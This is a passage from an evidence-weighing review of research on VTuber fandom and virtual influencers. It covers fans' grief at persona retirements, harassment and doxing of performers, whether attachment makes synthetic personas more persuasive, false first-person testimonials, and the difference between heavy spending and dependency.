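The time windows are another problem. In the last month of a well-loved persona, lapsed fans often return and people send money as a goodbye, so the starting figure may be unusually high. Payments in a new channel's first month may be unusually low, because YouTube requires channels to qualify before they can accept superchats or memberships, while curiosity about the debut may inflate the early viewing figures. Wei and Tyson also did not compare their results with the rest of the industry over the same years, when audiences were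 changing after the pandemic.

The 76.3% is therefore a fair measure of how hard the first month is, but not of what share of fans loved the character alone. The evidence for attachment to performers is in some ways stronger, because it emerged despite all these obstacles. Former payers made up 41% of the people who paid the new persona and supplied 58.5% of her income. They had tracked down an unadvertised channel and paid to support a character they had never seen before, which is hard to explain unless they cared about the person playing her.

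### Grieving for someone who is still alive

Lee and colleagues studied the same kind of loss through what fans wrote. They chose the two VTuber retirements that English-speaking Reddit users had discussed most, and two of the researchers coded 13,655 posts and comments by hand. The material covers almost three years and four forums.

Kiryu Coco, a bilingual dragon character known for swearing, "graduated" from the agency hololive on 1 July 2021. The term comes from Japanese idol groups and means an announced and usually amicable departure. Her fans had about three weeks' notice. Her farewell stream included a concert and conversations with her colleagues, and close to half a million people watched it live. Uruha Rushia, a necromancer character from the same agency, had no farewell. The agency's owner, COVER, announced on 24 February 2022 that it was ending her contract immediately, and her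 videos disappeared from public view about a month later.

Fans of both described crying, losing sleep and feeling physically ill, and a few wrote that they might harm themselves. Sadness, shock, concern, disapproval and confusion became less common in posts over time. At the reported rate, the odds that a post expressed sadness fell by about two-thirds in a year. Loyalty became more common, with fans promising to support the persona or her performer forever. Regret also became more common overall, although it declined among Coco's fans. Fans often regretted not having watched or paid more while there was time. Longing did not clearly change.

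Expressions of love rose during the first three weeks, as in an earlier study of the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, but fell over the longer period. Lee and colleagues suspect that fans had begun to express the same feeling as loyalty. Alternatively, the people posting may have changed. Fans who still write in a retired VTuber's forum two years later are likely to be loyal, while those who have got over the retirement have stopped posting. The study compared posts from different times and did not follow individual fans, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

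The farewell appears to have helped. Posts about Coco were less likely than posts about Rushia to express shock, confusion, concern or disapproval, and more likely to express love, loyalty and respect. The odds of a disapproving post were about 91% lower for Coco. Her fans wrote that the weeks before her last stream had eased much of the pain, while Rushia's complained that they "can't even say goodbye". The paper leaves unclear which retirement made people sadder. It reports less sadness about Coco, but the odds ratio beside that statement is 1.36, which would mean more.

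The comparison includes only one retirement of each kind, so it cannot isolate the effect of the farewell stream. Coco left on apparently good terms and her videos stayed online, whereas Rushia's fans learned of an alleged breach of contract, worried about her health and then saw her videos taken down. Some of them gathered on a forum to count down the hours until the removal. A farewell stream after a similar dismissal might have consoled fans much less.

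Visitors from elsewhere on Reddit were baffled by the grief, since the performers were alive, and one asked "why is the tone here like a funeral?" Many fans knew the performers were alive and were surprised at their own reaction. Some compared the loss to losing a friend or relative, and others to the death of a fictional character. Their posts contain good evidence of attachment to the performer. Fans worried about the mental health of the woman behind Rushia, and the worry faded partly because they learnt she was all right when she returned under a new persona.

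Some fans still grieved after the performer returned, which suggests that they had not been attached only to her. Fans who had found her new personas said they gradually stopped watching because the personas "are not the same", even where they thought the personality had not changed. They missed the old kinds of stream and, above all, the other hololive members, with whom she could no longer appear. Lee and colleagues conclude that the performer, the viewers and the performer's fellow VTubers all help to create a VTuber's identity. Neither thought experiment allows for a fan keeping the actor or the avatar but losing the friendships that made her fun to watch.

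### Exclusivity and the Rushia case

Rushia's performer had played a possessive character who acted jealous when viewers mentioned other women during her streams. Many viewers enjoyed this as comedy, but a performer who pretends to demand faithfulness from her fans may lead some of them to expect it from her. Her channel also took in more than $3 million in superchats, and a fan who has spent a great deal of money may feel that the arrangement is serious.

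In February 2022 a message from a male singer appeared on the VTuber Uruha Rushia's screen during a stream, and some fans concluded that the two were a couple. A human streamer's partner might cause a day of gossip, but this rumour gave the performer a private life that did not fit the character, and fans who had half believed in the character felt betrayed. The blog essay *Kizuna AI, Uruha Rushia, and the Search for Authenticity* by Ogiue Maniax contrasts this with the trouble over Kizuna AI, whose fans feared that the company would remove the person behind the avatar, while Rushia's scandal came from showing too much of the person behind hers. According to the essay, superchats made matters worse because fans often express devotion to VTubers through money, and the same events could hardly have happened to a VTuber who only uploaded clips.

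COVER dismissed her two weeks later. Its stated reason was breach of contract, not her private life, so the dismissal can't be blamed on jealous fans. But their expectations had already harmed her by turning an ordinary message into a crisis that she had to manage in public while still playing the character. Lee and colleagues mention possible signs that she was under severe stress before the dismissal.

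The number of fans who expected exclusivity is unknown. In the Reddit material, only a few admitted to being in love with the persona, and they were often embarrassed about it. Most of the disapproval there was aimed at the agency rather than at Rushia. But Rushia streamed in Japanese, so English-speaking Reddit users are a poor guide to her angriest fans. Even a small number of angry fans can do a streamer a lot of harm, because she has to read their messages whether or not those fans are typical.

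### Harassment after a reincarnation

Performers who return under a new identity do not seem to escape hostile viewers. In Wei and Tyson's 12 cases, the share of chat messages that an automated moderation model flagged as harassing rose by 67.7% on average after the performer returned. The share rose in 11 cases and more than doubled in four.

This is a share of a chat with about a third fewer messages, so the average number of harassing messages may have risen by only about a tenth, by a rough calculation from the two averages. The share may have grown partly because friendly viewers who used to dilute the abuse left. That is little comfort to the performer, whose chat is nastier either way. The model may also have misclassified some jokes as abuse, since VTuber fans like to tease their favourites with a barrage of mocking memes, which they call "persecution".

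Of the people who harassed the new personas, 37.2% had already harassed the old ones. Another 41.4% had watched the old persona without harassing her, and 21.3% were new. Wei and Tyson treat the 41.4% as confirmation that a reincarnation can turn supporters into antagonists. Some of them surely were supporters, but the group includes anyone who had typed something inoffensive, and a passing viewer's later abuse doesn't necessarily mean that they felt betrayed.

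The researchers read 1,200 of the messages, 100 for each performer, and judged that 68.8% had nothing to do with the reincarnation. About 11% accused the performer of abandoning or betraying her fans. Others raised old scandals, blamed her for damage to her former agency and colleagues, or mocked the people still watching. Heartbroken fans are therefore a source of the abuse, but probably not the main one. Their complaints also shed light on attachment, because fans would accuse a new character of abandoning them only if they believed the same person was performing it.

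### Doxing and the protection of anonymity

An avatar protects a performer only as long as people do not connect it with her name, face or address. Doxing can bring hostility from a chat to her home or family. It may also expose her to people who were never hostile. One viewer told Lu and colleagues about a fan who searched for information on a performer, found a photograph that did not match how he had imagined her, and never watched her again. She had not posted the photograph herself, and had deliberately kept her face out of her work.

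Many fans help to protect this anonymity, though not always for selfless reasons. The first rule of a large Chinese VTuber forum forbids discussion of performers' identities, except for what the performers have themselves implied in their activities. The main hololive forum on Reddit bans even hints. Most of the viewers Lu and colleagues interviewed were curious about performers but condemned prying. Some cited privacy, some wanted to keep a perfect image of the character, and some recognised that the rules suited the agencies but followed them anyway.

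The protection is incomplete, partly because voices are hard to disguise. One viewer in the study by Yin and colleagues recognised a VTuber by accident while listening to a song. The link between an old persona and a new one is also often common knowledge on fan forums, which leads both supporters and harassers to the new channel. A performer leaving an agency therefore has an awkward choice, because any hint that helps her paying fans follow her also helps harassers find her.

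Wei and colleagues present AI VTubers as a way to avoid the risks of depending on a human performer, though Neuro-sama's developer has already received threats. Operator disclosure could end human performers' anonymity, but fans don't need anybody's name to know that an agency treats its staff decently. To protect performers' anonymity in their research, Wei and Tyson identified them only by codes and did not reveal which old and new personas belonged to the same performer, even though many fans already knew.

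## Whether attachment makes a synthetic persona more persuasive

Some fans follow a VTuber performer to a new persona and pay her again. Their devotion is weak evidence that they would buy what she recommends, and even weaker evidence that they would take her medical or political advice, because fans can pay a streamer they like without believing anything she says.

Marketing researchers usually explain the persuasive power of attachment as a sequence of steps:

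1. Someone sees the persona again and again.
2. They come to feel close to her.
3. Feeling close, they judge her to be more expert, trustworthy and likeable, which researchers call source credibility.
4. They resist less. In particular, they make less use of their persuasion knowledge, the awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how.
5. They buy the product or accept the claim.

This process is plausible because it is roughly how people come to take advice from real friends, but it could fail at any step. For example, a fan may adore a character and still think she knows nothing about skin care.

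### The evidence for each step

The month-long Dutch experiment comes closest to testing whether exposure creates closeness. But all the women in it saw daily posts, so it cannot show how much less attached they would have been if they had seen fewer. In Boyd and colleagues' survey, closeness correlated only modestly with how often people looked at a celebrity's posts.

To study the later steps, researchers mostly randomise the endorser but only measure the attachment. Rejón-Guardia, Palomas-Gómez and Molinillo (2026), in *Effects of Product Type on Persuasion Mechanisms of Human and Virtual Influencers*, approached people in public places across Spain and randomly assigned 1,681 of them to see an endorsement by a human or a virtual influencer. The product was either a cosmetic cream or a nutritional supplement. Participants then rated how close they felt to the influencer, how credible the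 brand was and whether they would buy. Those who felt closer found the brand more credible (a correlation of 0.53) and were more willing to buy (0.67).

Random assignment makes the groups who saw different influencers comparable, but it doesn't do the same for people who felt close to an influencer and people who didn't. Those who felt close may already have owned her albums, or may rate everything highly. The 0.67 is therefore an ordinary correlation, even though it comes from an experiment.

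*Human vs metahuman brand endorsements* (2026) adds a comparison group who saw the brand with no endorser. In experiments with 199 and 297 people, a human influencer increased online engagement with the brand, mainly through "attachment transfer", in which fondness for the influencer spreads to the brand. An AI-generated influencer could also increase engagement. A good fit between influencer and brand strengthened the transfer only for human influencers. The researchers again randomised the endorsement, not the attachment, and engaging with a brand online falls far short of buying from it.

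The evidence that credibility lowers resistance is weaker. In *Virtual Influencer Credibility and Purchase Intention* (2026), a survey of 350 Chinese consumers, those who found virtual influencers more credible were less sceptical, and the less sceptical were more willing to buy. The causation between credibility and scepticism could easily be reversed, since a sceptical person will probably rate any influencer as less credible.

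The largest attempt to model several steps of persuasion together is *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 64,545 participants. Virtual influencers who seemed more human also seemed more credible (a standardised coefficient of 0.43). Credibility had a small direct link with the intention to buy (0.10) and a larger indirect one (0.36) through customers' engagement and attitudes. The analysis combined correlations and excluded experiments that compared virtual with human influencers. It also left out parasocial interaction, because too few studies had reported the necessary figures, so it did not test whether attachment makes virtual influencers more persuasive.

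### What a survey of followers can show

Yin, Pei and colleagues surveyed 372 followers of virtual influencers in China for *Virtual influencer marketing*. Nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25. Followers who were happy to belong to the influencer's community tended to feel closer to the influencer (0.58). Merely thinking of oneself as a member was more weakly associated with closeness (0.31). The survey had no question about whether followers had bought anything, so it cannot link attachment to buying.

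If the survey had recorded purchases and the most attached followers had bought the most, attachment might have led them to buy. But buying the influencer's jacket might also have made them feel closer to her, or an interest in fashion might have led them both to follow her and to buy clothes. The survey would also have missed people who bought the jacket, hated it and unfollowed her. The researchers adjusted their results for age, gender, education and how long people had followed her, but they could not adjust for anything they had not recorded.

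A proper test would have to change how attached people are to the persona. Researchers could create a new virtual influencer and show one group two months of her chatty personal posts and another group the same number of posts about scenery. Both groups would then get the same advertisement with a discount code. If the first group felt closer to her and used the code more, attachment would be a likely cause, though the personal posts might also have changed something else, such as how honest she seemed.

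Such a test is slow and expensive, which probably explains why most experiments show people a stranger for a few minutes. *Are Influencers Effective Marketers?*, a Foster School of Business account of a meta-analysis by one of its authors, Shailendra Pratap Jain, reports that the experiments capture short-term effects and that almost nothing is known about customers' loyalty over years. Such experiments therefore don't cover attachment like that of a VTuber's fans, who have invested years in the persona.

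### Virtual and human endorsers compared

If people feel less close to virtual endorsers and closeness increases sales, then virtual endorsers should sell less. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) pooled 571 effects from 135 experiments on influencers of all kinds. Human influencers were more effective than virtual ones, and influencers in general seemed to owe their effect to their credibility and attractiveness.

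A research team in Hong Kong has twice compared virtual influencers with human ones. *Integrating Frameworks in Human-Computer Interaction* (Looi, Chu and Liu, 2025) combined 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and found virtual influencers generally less persuasive, especially in what people thought of them. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) used 46 experiments and found that people had less favourable attitudes to virtual influencers and their messages, but that their intentions and behaviour were much the same as with human influencers.

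That divided result fits poorly with the proposed sequence. If closeness and credibility were the main reasons people buy, an endorser whom people like less should also sell less. Perhaps liking the endorser matters less than marketers think, as the small direct coefficient of 0.10 for credibility also suggests. Or liking an endorser less may reduce people's intention to buy, but by too little for the experiments to detect. Evidence on actual behaviour is scarce. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* explains in its appendix that it used willingness to buy because earlier research had mainly measured that. It also cites some studies in which human influencers did better than virtual ones, some in which they did about equally well, and some in which they did worse.

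Popularity may account for part of the disagreement. Chu and colleagues found that virtual influencers were at a disadvantage when their follower counts were low or hidden, but that the difference was negligible when the counts were high. A large following may reassure people that an unfamiliar, odd-looking character is worth listening to. If so, many experiments would underestimate how persuasive famous characters such as Lil Miquela are, since a fictitious influencer in a questionnaire usually has no history and no fans.

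Rejón-Guardia and colleagues compared two existing virtual influencers, Lil Miquela and Bermuda, with the singers Rosalía and Aitana. They report that people identified more with the singers and felt closer to them, and that the gap in closeness was wider for the cream than for the supplement. But the participants were in Spain and had probably been hearing Rosalía's songs for years. Rosalía has 27.6 million followers, while Bermuda has 224,000. The comparison is therefore at least partly between a national star and a character many participants hardly knew.

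The paper's correlation table also does not fit its main result. Influencer type has almost no correlation with closeness (0.02), while product type has a clear one (0.38). The two labels may be swapped only in the table. If they are also swapped in the analysis, the finding would be about creams and supplements, not humans and avatars.

Researchers also disagree about how human a virtual endorser should look. Both Hong Kong analyses found human-like characters more persuasive than anime-like ones. MediaCat's *Influencer study* reports an experiment in which cartoon-like influencers produced more engagement and willingness to buy than human-like ones, and about as much as real people, particularly for digital products. The researchers think consumers prefer endorsers who "clearly signal either authentic human agency or unambiguous artificiality". The type of product may matter as much as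 the endorser's appearance, since recommending an app doesn't require a body.

### Disagreement about authenticity

Virtual influencers usually seem less authentic than human ones. An experiment with 352 people, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Are human or virtual influencers more effective when advertising products*, found this for practical products, status symbols and experiences. The lower authenticity was associated with lower opinions of the brand and less willingness to buy. *Is the Virtual Less Authentic?* reviewed 73 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Most found human influencers more credible, though some found that it depended on the circumstances.

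*Virtual Influencers vs. Human Influencers in the Context of Influencer Marketing* (2024) expected the same, but its 130 participants rated virtual influencers as more authentic than human ones, especially if they strongly believed that machines are objective and unbiased. According to Syracuse University's *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?* (2025), people with that belief also rated virtual influencers as more influential. The belief is mistaken when applied to characters like Lil Miquela, because a marketing team usually writes her opinions, and rendering her face on a computer doesn't make the team impartial.

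With 130 people, the contrary result could be due to chance, but "authentic" also has several meanings. *Impact of Influencer's Authenticity and Credibility on Purchase Intention* (Ying, Sungailaitė and Dikčius, 2026) cites a distinction between being true to an ideal, true to fact and true to oneself. A virtual influencer can be true to her own character even if every fact about her life is made up. Neuro-sama's fans seem to mean this consistency when they call her genuine, but someone deciding whether to believe a product review needs the review to be true to fact.

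Ying and colleagues showed 281 Lithuanian social media users the same photograph of a young man, described either as a robot living in London or as a British guitarist and singer. People who found him more authentic were more willing to buy, whichever description they had read. Using one photograph ruled out differences in looks, but the human was also described as having a talent that the robot lacked. Since the researchers measured authenticity without varying it, the result doesn't show that making a character seem more authentic would make people more willing to buy.

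### Touch, taste and smell

Some of the clearest experimental evidence concerns what the endorser talks about. Zhou, Yan and Jiang (*Making Sense?*, 2023) suspected that people can imagine a computer-made character seeing and hearing, because phones and robot vacuum cleaners already seem to, but have trouble imagining it tasting soup. They invented an influencer called Rico and described Rico to some participants as human and to others as virtual. In separate pretests, people found the two versions equally attractive, trustworthy and expert.

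In one experiment, 982 people read a tweet in which Rico recommended a hotel because everything there looked, sounded, felt, smelled or tasted great. They then rated, from one to seven, how likely they were to book it.

| What Rico praised | Virtual Rico | Human Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Looks | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| Sounds | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Feel | 3.06 | 3.75 |
| Smell | 2.86 | 3.64 |
| Taste | 3.15 | 3.68 |

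The differences for sight and hearing could easily be due to chance. Those for touch, smell and taste are moderate, between a third and a half of a standard deviation. The difference for taste was bigger in a restaurant recommendation. Among 387 people, praise for the food's taste scored 3.05 when Rico was virtual and 4.34 when he was human, a difference of about 0.8 of a standard deviation. Praise for how everything looked worked about equally well from either.

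Zhou and colleagues also ran real advertisements for sleep headphones on a shopping website, where 6,522 people each saw one of four versions. When the advertisement described how the headphones felt, 2.00% of people clicked on the version with a human endorser and 0.70% on the version with a virtual one. When it described the sound, the figures were 1.10% and 1.58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The touch result is based on only 48 clicks, 37 for the human endorser and 11 for the virtual one, but it comes from behaviour in a real shop, which studies in this field rarely observe.

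These results suggest that a persona's general credibility does not settle whether people believe a particular claim. People found the two Ricos equally trustworthy but still discounted what the virtual one said about things he couldn't know. They judged the claim as well as the speaker, as a sensible person would if a friend recommended a restaurant without having eaten there. The gap narrowed when the researchers told participants about new technology that would let virtual influencers feel, smell and taste. A company could therefore regain some of the lost persuasiveness by convincing people that its influencer had such sensors, whether or not it did.

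### When a persona claims an experience it cannot have had

Companies have used virtual influencers to promote how products feel. Zhou and colleagues describe a post in which the virtual influencer Ling applied Gucci lipstick and praised how it felt, and consumers doubted that she could feel it. A campaign for the skin-care brand SK-II featured another virtual influencer, Imma, and focused on how the product feels.

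Suppose a virtual influencer with no performer says that a cream has left her skin softer. The claim is false because she has no skin, and it would be just as false if the company had paid nothing. Adding "paid partnership" shows the audience why somebody wrote the claim and lets them allow for bias. A human influencer who is paid to praise a cream may have used it every night for a month, in which case her report is true and provides a little evidence despite the bias. The virtual influencer's claim provides none, because nobody has had the experience it describes.

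If a dermatological trial showed that the cream softens skin, the influencer could truthfully cite it. She could also report what someone on her team thought after trying the cream. But she could not truthfully give a first-person testimonial, however good the cream is.

A VTuber's performer can use the cream, so the VTuber's claim that it feels nice may be true or, as with any human endorser, a lie. AI personas can also have done some of the things they talk about. Neuro-sama could fairly say that she has played *osu!*, though it is harder to say whether she could have enjoyed it.

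The objection that a virtual influencer's testimonial is only fiction seems right where everyone can see the pretence and the advertisement gives no further information, as with a cartoon animal on a cereal box. It is less convincing when a photorealistic woman reports that her redness went down after two weeks, because that sounds like the result of a trial on one person. The objection also assumes that the audience knows the persona is artificial, and in the experiments on Rico the researchers had told participants this.

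Even people who know a persona is virtual do not completely discount these claims. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 200 participants rated how well Rico could use each of the five senses. The virtual Rico scored 5.05 out of seven for taste, compared with 5.86 for the human. Some participants were probably going along with the fiction, but such a high score for a character that cannot taste is a reason not to assume that audiences automatically correct for impossible claims.

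### Invented doctors, political personas and fraud

The experiments described here mostly concern ordinary consumer goods. They did not measure whether anyone changed a medical treatment, voted differently or sent money to a fraudster, so their results apply to those cases only by analogy.

Figures about reach are a poor substitute for evidence of persuasion. Brands' spending reflects what they hope an influencer will achieve, and a follower count includes people who are just curious. Ying and colleagues cite an industry survey in which nearly a third of consumers said that virtual influencers' endorsements had affected their purchases, but people are bad at knowing what they would have bought otherwise. In the headphone test, 6,522 people saw an advertisement and 89 of them (about 1.4%) clicked, but clicks don't show how many people bought the headphones.

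A low rate of persuasion can still matter when the claim is dangerous. If an invented doctor's video reached two million people and one in a thousand stopped taking a medicine that worked, 2,000 people would be at risk. A researcher who knew only how many people the video reached could not tell whether 2,000 of them had stopped or two.

An invented doctor may not need attachment to be persuasive. A white coat and a confident explanation of joint pain could sell a supplement to someone who has never seen the character before. "I have prescribed this to my patients for twenty years" is false in the same way as the claim about soft skin, since the character has no patients. But viewers are less likely to notice, because the sentence doesn't draw attention to a sense the character lacks. Some people may also trust a doctor they know to be artificial, if they think machines are objective. *How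 and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* found weak evidence that credibility matters more to older consumers, who buy a lot of health products, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Attachment could matter more for a political persona that posts every day for months. But an invented patriot or activist will mostly attract people who already agree with it, so it might gain a million followers without changing their opinions. It could still affect what they donate to or how common they think their views are. To find out whether the persona changes minds, researchers would have to show its posts to a random half of a group and compare how opinions change in each half.

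Fraud leaves a record of payments, which is better evidence of an effect than view counts. But payments alone do not separate the appeal of the persona from the appeal of what the victim was promised, such as an impossible return on an investment. The role of attachment is clearest in romance fraud, where the fraudster builds closeness in order to ask for money. However, a romance fraudster replies to the victim personally, often for weeks, which creates a false two-way relationship. A virtual influencer's followers mostly know that the relationship is one-sided, so evidence of what people will do for a supposed lover may be a poor guide to what they will do for an influencer.

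## Spending, dependency and harm to fans

A fan can be harmed without believing anything false. Someone who knows that a VTuber is a performer behind a drawing, and who has never bought anything she advertised, can still send her his rent money or give up his friends to watch her. People often call both addiction, along with much behaviour that harms nobody, so it helps to distinguish enthusiasm, heavy spending and dependency before looking at any figures.

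### Telling dependency from enthusiasm

Enthusiasm is strong liking, which a questionnaire or viewing records can show. Heavy spending means paying far more than most fans do. Payment records can show heavy spending, but they can't show harm without information about the payer's income, savings and debts. Dependency is attachment that a person cannot easily reduce and that damages other parts of life, such as work, sleep, savings or friendships. Showing it takes evidence that the person has tried to cut down and failed, or would fail, and that the attachment caused the damage.

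Questionnaires tend to measure these elements separately. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one scale for emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot, and another for problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences. Fans who grieve when a persona ends would probably score high for emotional dependence, but so would anyone who had just lost a friend.

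Hana, the first of three invented fans, is an anaesthetist who sends her favourite VTuber $600 a month. She has savings and a busy social life, and when she moved house she skipped two months of streams without much regret. She is an enthusiast who spends heavily, but nothing suggests she is dependent.

Tom pays $5 a month for a membership. Over the past year he has stopped answering his friends' messages, and he watches old streams until four in the morning. He has twice resolved to stop at midnight and given up within days. He looks dependent, though he spends little, but it is unclear whether the streams caused his problems. If he became depressed first and started watching because he couldn't sleep, his watching may be a symptom of the depression, or may even comfort him.

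Leila, who also sends $600 a month, meets every part of the definition. The money comes from a part-time wage and loans from her brother. She cancels plans with friends to avoid missing a stream, and has deleted her card details three times and entered them again each time.

A platform that ranked its customers by spending would place Hana and Leila next to each other and overlook Tom. A spending limit would not help him either.

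### A small group of payers

*Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (Zhao, Diep and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of superchats. It covers over a million hours of public YouTube streams by 1,923 VTubers, from early 2017 to July 2023. In that time, 6.75 million people typed at least one chat message. Of these, 7.96% sent a superchat, 12.65% bought a membership, and more than 80% paid nothing. People who watched without typing do not appear in the data, so the share of the whole audience who paid must be lower.

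Most superchats cost between $1 and $10. The researchers defined loyal viewers as people who chatted in at least half of a VTuber's streams for two months running. Across VTubers, the median share of viewers who sent superchats was 5%, compared with 14% among loyal viewers and 22% among members. Loyal viewers sent superchats of about the same size as everybody else's, but gave more in total because they sent them far more often.

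To measure how unequally a VTuber's payers contributed, Zhao and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which approaches one when a single person in a large group pays everything. Suppose five people send a VTuber $4, $4, $6, $10 and $76, or $100 altogether. To find the coefficient, multiply the amounts, from smallest to largest, by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and add the results:

−16 − 8 + 0 + 20 + 304 = 300

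Dividing that sum by the number of people times the total (5 × $100 = $500) gives 0.6. If all five had sent $20 each, the sum and the coefficient would both be zero.

The figure was around 0.6 or higher for most VTubers, and it levelled off between 0.8 and 0.9 for those with the most payers. It measures inequality only among payers, because the calculation leaves out everyone who paid nothing.

This concentration doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The person who sent $76 might be Hana or Leila. The coefficient also doesn't depend on the size of the sums. If all five people had paid a hundred times as much, the biggest payer would have spent $7,600 and the coefficient would still be 0.6. If five students had each borrowed $2,000 to send, it would be zero, which indicates perfect equality. The study also added up each person's payments over the whole period, so a fan who sent $5 a month for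 three years would have contributed $180, 36 times as much as a newcomer who sent $5 once, and might never have missed the money.

Researchers can still use the records to decide where to look for financial harm. If a VTuber's income depends on a small group of fans, any serious harm from superchats is probably in that group, and researchers could ask its members about their finances. YouTube's spending limit, which is $2,000 a week according to the study, offers them little protection because it allows a fan to spend more than $100,000 a year.

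### How streams invite payment

The more a viewer pays for a superchat, the longer YouTube displays it in a bright colour. When the performer reads the message aloud and thanks the sender by name, the sender gets a moment of her attention, and other viewers see that paying can get them the same.

Zhao and colleagues looked closely at 100 streams and found that superchats came in bursts. People sent them as greetings at the beginning and end, to celebrate funny or touching moments, and during arguments when they wanted the performer to see their opinion. The researchers take the bursts as a sign of impulse buying, prompted by the moment and by other viewers. This is probably true of some payments, but a fan who sets aside $10 in advance for a birthday stream will also pay at the same time as everybody else, without acting on impulse.

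Birthday concerts, joint concerts and the unveiling of a new avatar produced the largest spikes in income. Such events are scarce by nature. A fan who misses a birthday concert has to wait a year for the next one, and the performer may have retired by then.

Memberships work more slowly. Members get coloured usernames, exclusive emojis, members-only streams and a badge showing how many months they have belonged. The badge gives people a reason to stay, but evidently a weak one, since over 40% of members stopped within a month. A minority stayed for more than a year, and a few for more than four. Over half of all members joined only one VTuber's channel.

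Public websites also rank channels by superchat income, and the researchers checked their own totals against one of them. A ranking gives fans a reason to pay that has little to do with the stream, because their money can help push a favourite past her rivals. The study did not measure how much money the rankings bring in, or test any of these features experimentally. YouTube could test the coloured highlights by hiding them on a random selection of channels and seeing whether payments fell.

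Fans rarely mention perks when explaining why they pay. Zein (2025), in *Parasocial relationship as a predictor of viewers' willingness to sponsor virtual streamers*, surveyed Indonesian adults who watched VTubers for at least an hour a week, and 491 of them explained why they paid or might pay. About 62% wanted to show support, 14% said VTubers deserved the money because it was their job, and 11% mentioned special events. Only 9% wanted attention or interaction, and 2% wanted exclusive content or merchandise. Neuro-sama's fans likewise put affection first, although most of their paid messages tried to steer her. People may be reluctant to admit that they paid to hear their own name, so these answers don't rule out that the design influences their spending.

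### What surveys say about the money

Of the 812 viewers in Zein's survey, 609 (75%) had spent money on VTubers. This is far above the shares in the YouTube records, mainly because the survey recruited volunteers through social media and excluded casual viewers, and partly because it also counted merchandise. Among those who paid, 61% spent 100,000 rupiah (about $6) a month or less, while 10% spent more than 500,000 rupiah (about $30). Nearly half the sample were students, for whom $30 a month may be a lot, but the survey did not cover what respondents could afford.

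Viewers who felt closer to their favourite VTuber were more inclined to pay (a correlation of 0.39). Closeness accounted for about 15% of the variation in their intention to pay, so most of it came from other factors, perhaps including how much money they had.

Japan has broader surveys, because supporting a favourite performer or character is a recognised hobby there, called *oshikatsu*. The news site Unseen Japan reports a survey of 3,516 people by the business magazine Toyo Keizai. Almost half of those in their twenties called the hobby a financial burden, as did more than 40% of those in their thirties and forties. Around 500 respondents named merchandise as the heaviest cost, and around 450 named event fees. In a report by the advertising company Hakuhodo, teenage girls said they spent half their disposable income on their favourites.

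These figures are about fandom in general. Most of the girls' money went to male idols who perform in small clubs and male staff at themed cafes, all of them humans appearing in person. In another survey, VTubers ranked only ninth among the kinds of favourite that people aged 15 to 26 named. "Burden" is also vague, because it can include an expense that someone is glad to have. Half of a teenager's disposable income might be $20 if her parents pay for everything else.

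Debt and regret would be much better evidence of harm, but Unseen Japan gives no figures for either. It quotes a father whose child put the hobby before school, and Nishimura Kotaro, a psychiatrist who specialises in addiction. Nishimura considers some cases a relationship addiction as real as addiction to alcohol or gambling, but regards the hobby as a personal choice as long as people can still fulfil their role in society. His distinction is close to the one between Hana and Leila. A clinician's experience is good evidence that such cases exist, but not of how common they are, because people who are coping well don't seek treatment.

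### Comfort, loneliness and which comes first

Fans report benefits. Nearly all surveyed fans of Neuro-sama found her streams comforting, and Zein cites research in which VTuber streams helped people in China and Indonesia cope with isolation during the pandemic. Regular viewers can also talk to one another, which may matter more to some of them than the performer does.

*Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) combines 17 studies, several of them about virtual influencers or streamers. People with stronger parasocial feelings tended to report greater well-being (a correlation of 0.42), but also more problematic use of social media (0.33). The link with psychological distress was weaker and could be due to chance. When good and bad outcomes were combined, the link was much stronger for momentary parasocial interaction (0.56)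 than for lasting parasocial relationships (0.22), the kind long-standing VTuber fans have.

Enjoying a performer's company may well make people happier, but cheerful people may also warm to performers more easily. Problematic use raises a similar doubt, since a strong bond could lead people to watch compulsively, or long hours of watching could create the bond. Fourteen of the 17 studies were one-off surveys, which cannot separate these explanations. The studies are also rather mixed, and one is a survey about the actor Robin Williams. One of the studies closest to VTuber fandom surveyed 396 people about their favourite Twitch streamers and found that the link with well-being was small or absent.

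The best data on minors concern loneliness. In *Physical activity and adolescents' parasocial relationships with virtual idols*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,798 Chinese school students, most of them in the first three years of secondary school. Lonelier students were more attached to virtual idols (a correlation of 0.50), and the link was somewhat stronger among girls. In the students' answers, feeling neglected, lacking companionship, and having people around who were "not truly with me" were most closely linked to talking about the idol and caring about her life.

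A lonely thirteen-year-old may turn to a character who is always cheerful and never leaves her out. A student who spends every evening on an idol may also lose touch with classmates and become lonely, or a change of school may cause both the loneliness and the free evenings. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation and recommend team sports, since more active students were both less lonely and less attached. They surveyed the students only once, so their results can't show whether sport would help. They also measured only attachment, not whether anyone was unable to cut down or had been harmed by it.

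Li and colleagues report that parasocial feelings had their strongest associations among adolescents (0.44). That figure combines only three results, apparently all from one Spanish survey of 800 children aged 8 to 16. The survey measured discomfort, problematic use and copying dangerous behaviour, but not benefits. The result is therefore a reason to worry about children who are very attached to influencers, but it can't show that adolescents gain or lose more than adults.

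Studies of AI companions suggest why findings on loneliness are so mixed. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that people in Guangzhou who used AI for company tended to be less lonely than others, but that among those users, the more emotionally dependent tended to be lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study in which AI companionship was associated with greater well-being, most strongly among the loneliest people. A survey that treated every attached user as dependent would not distinguish between these groups.

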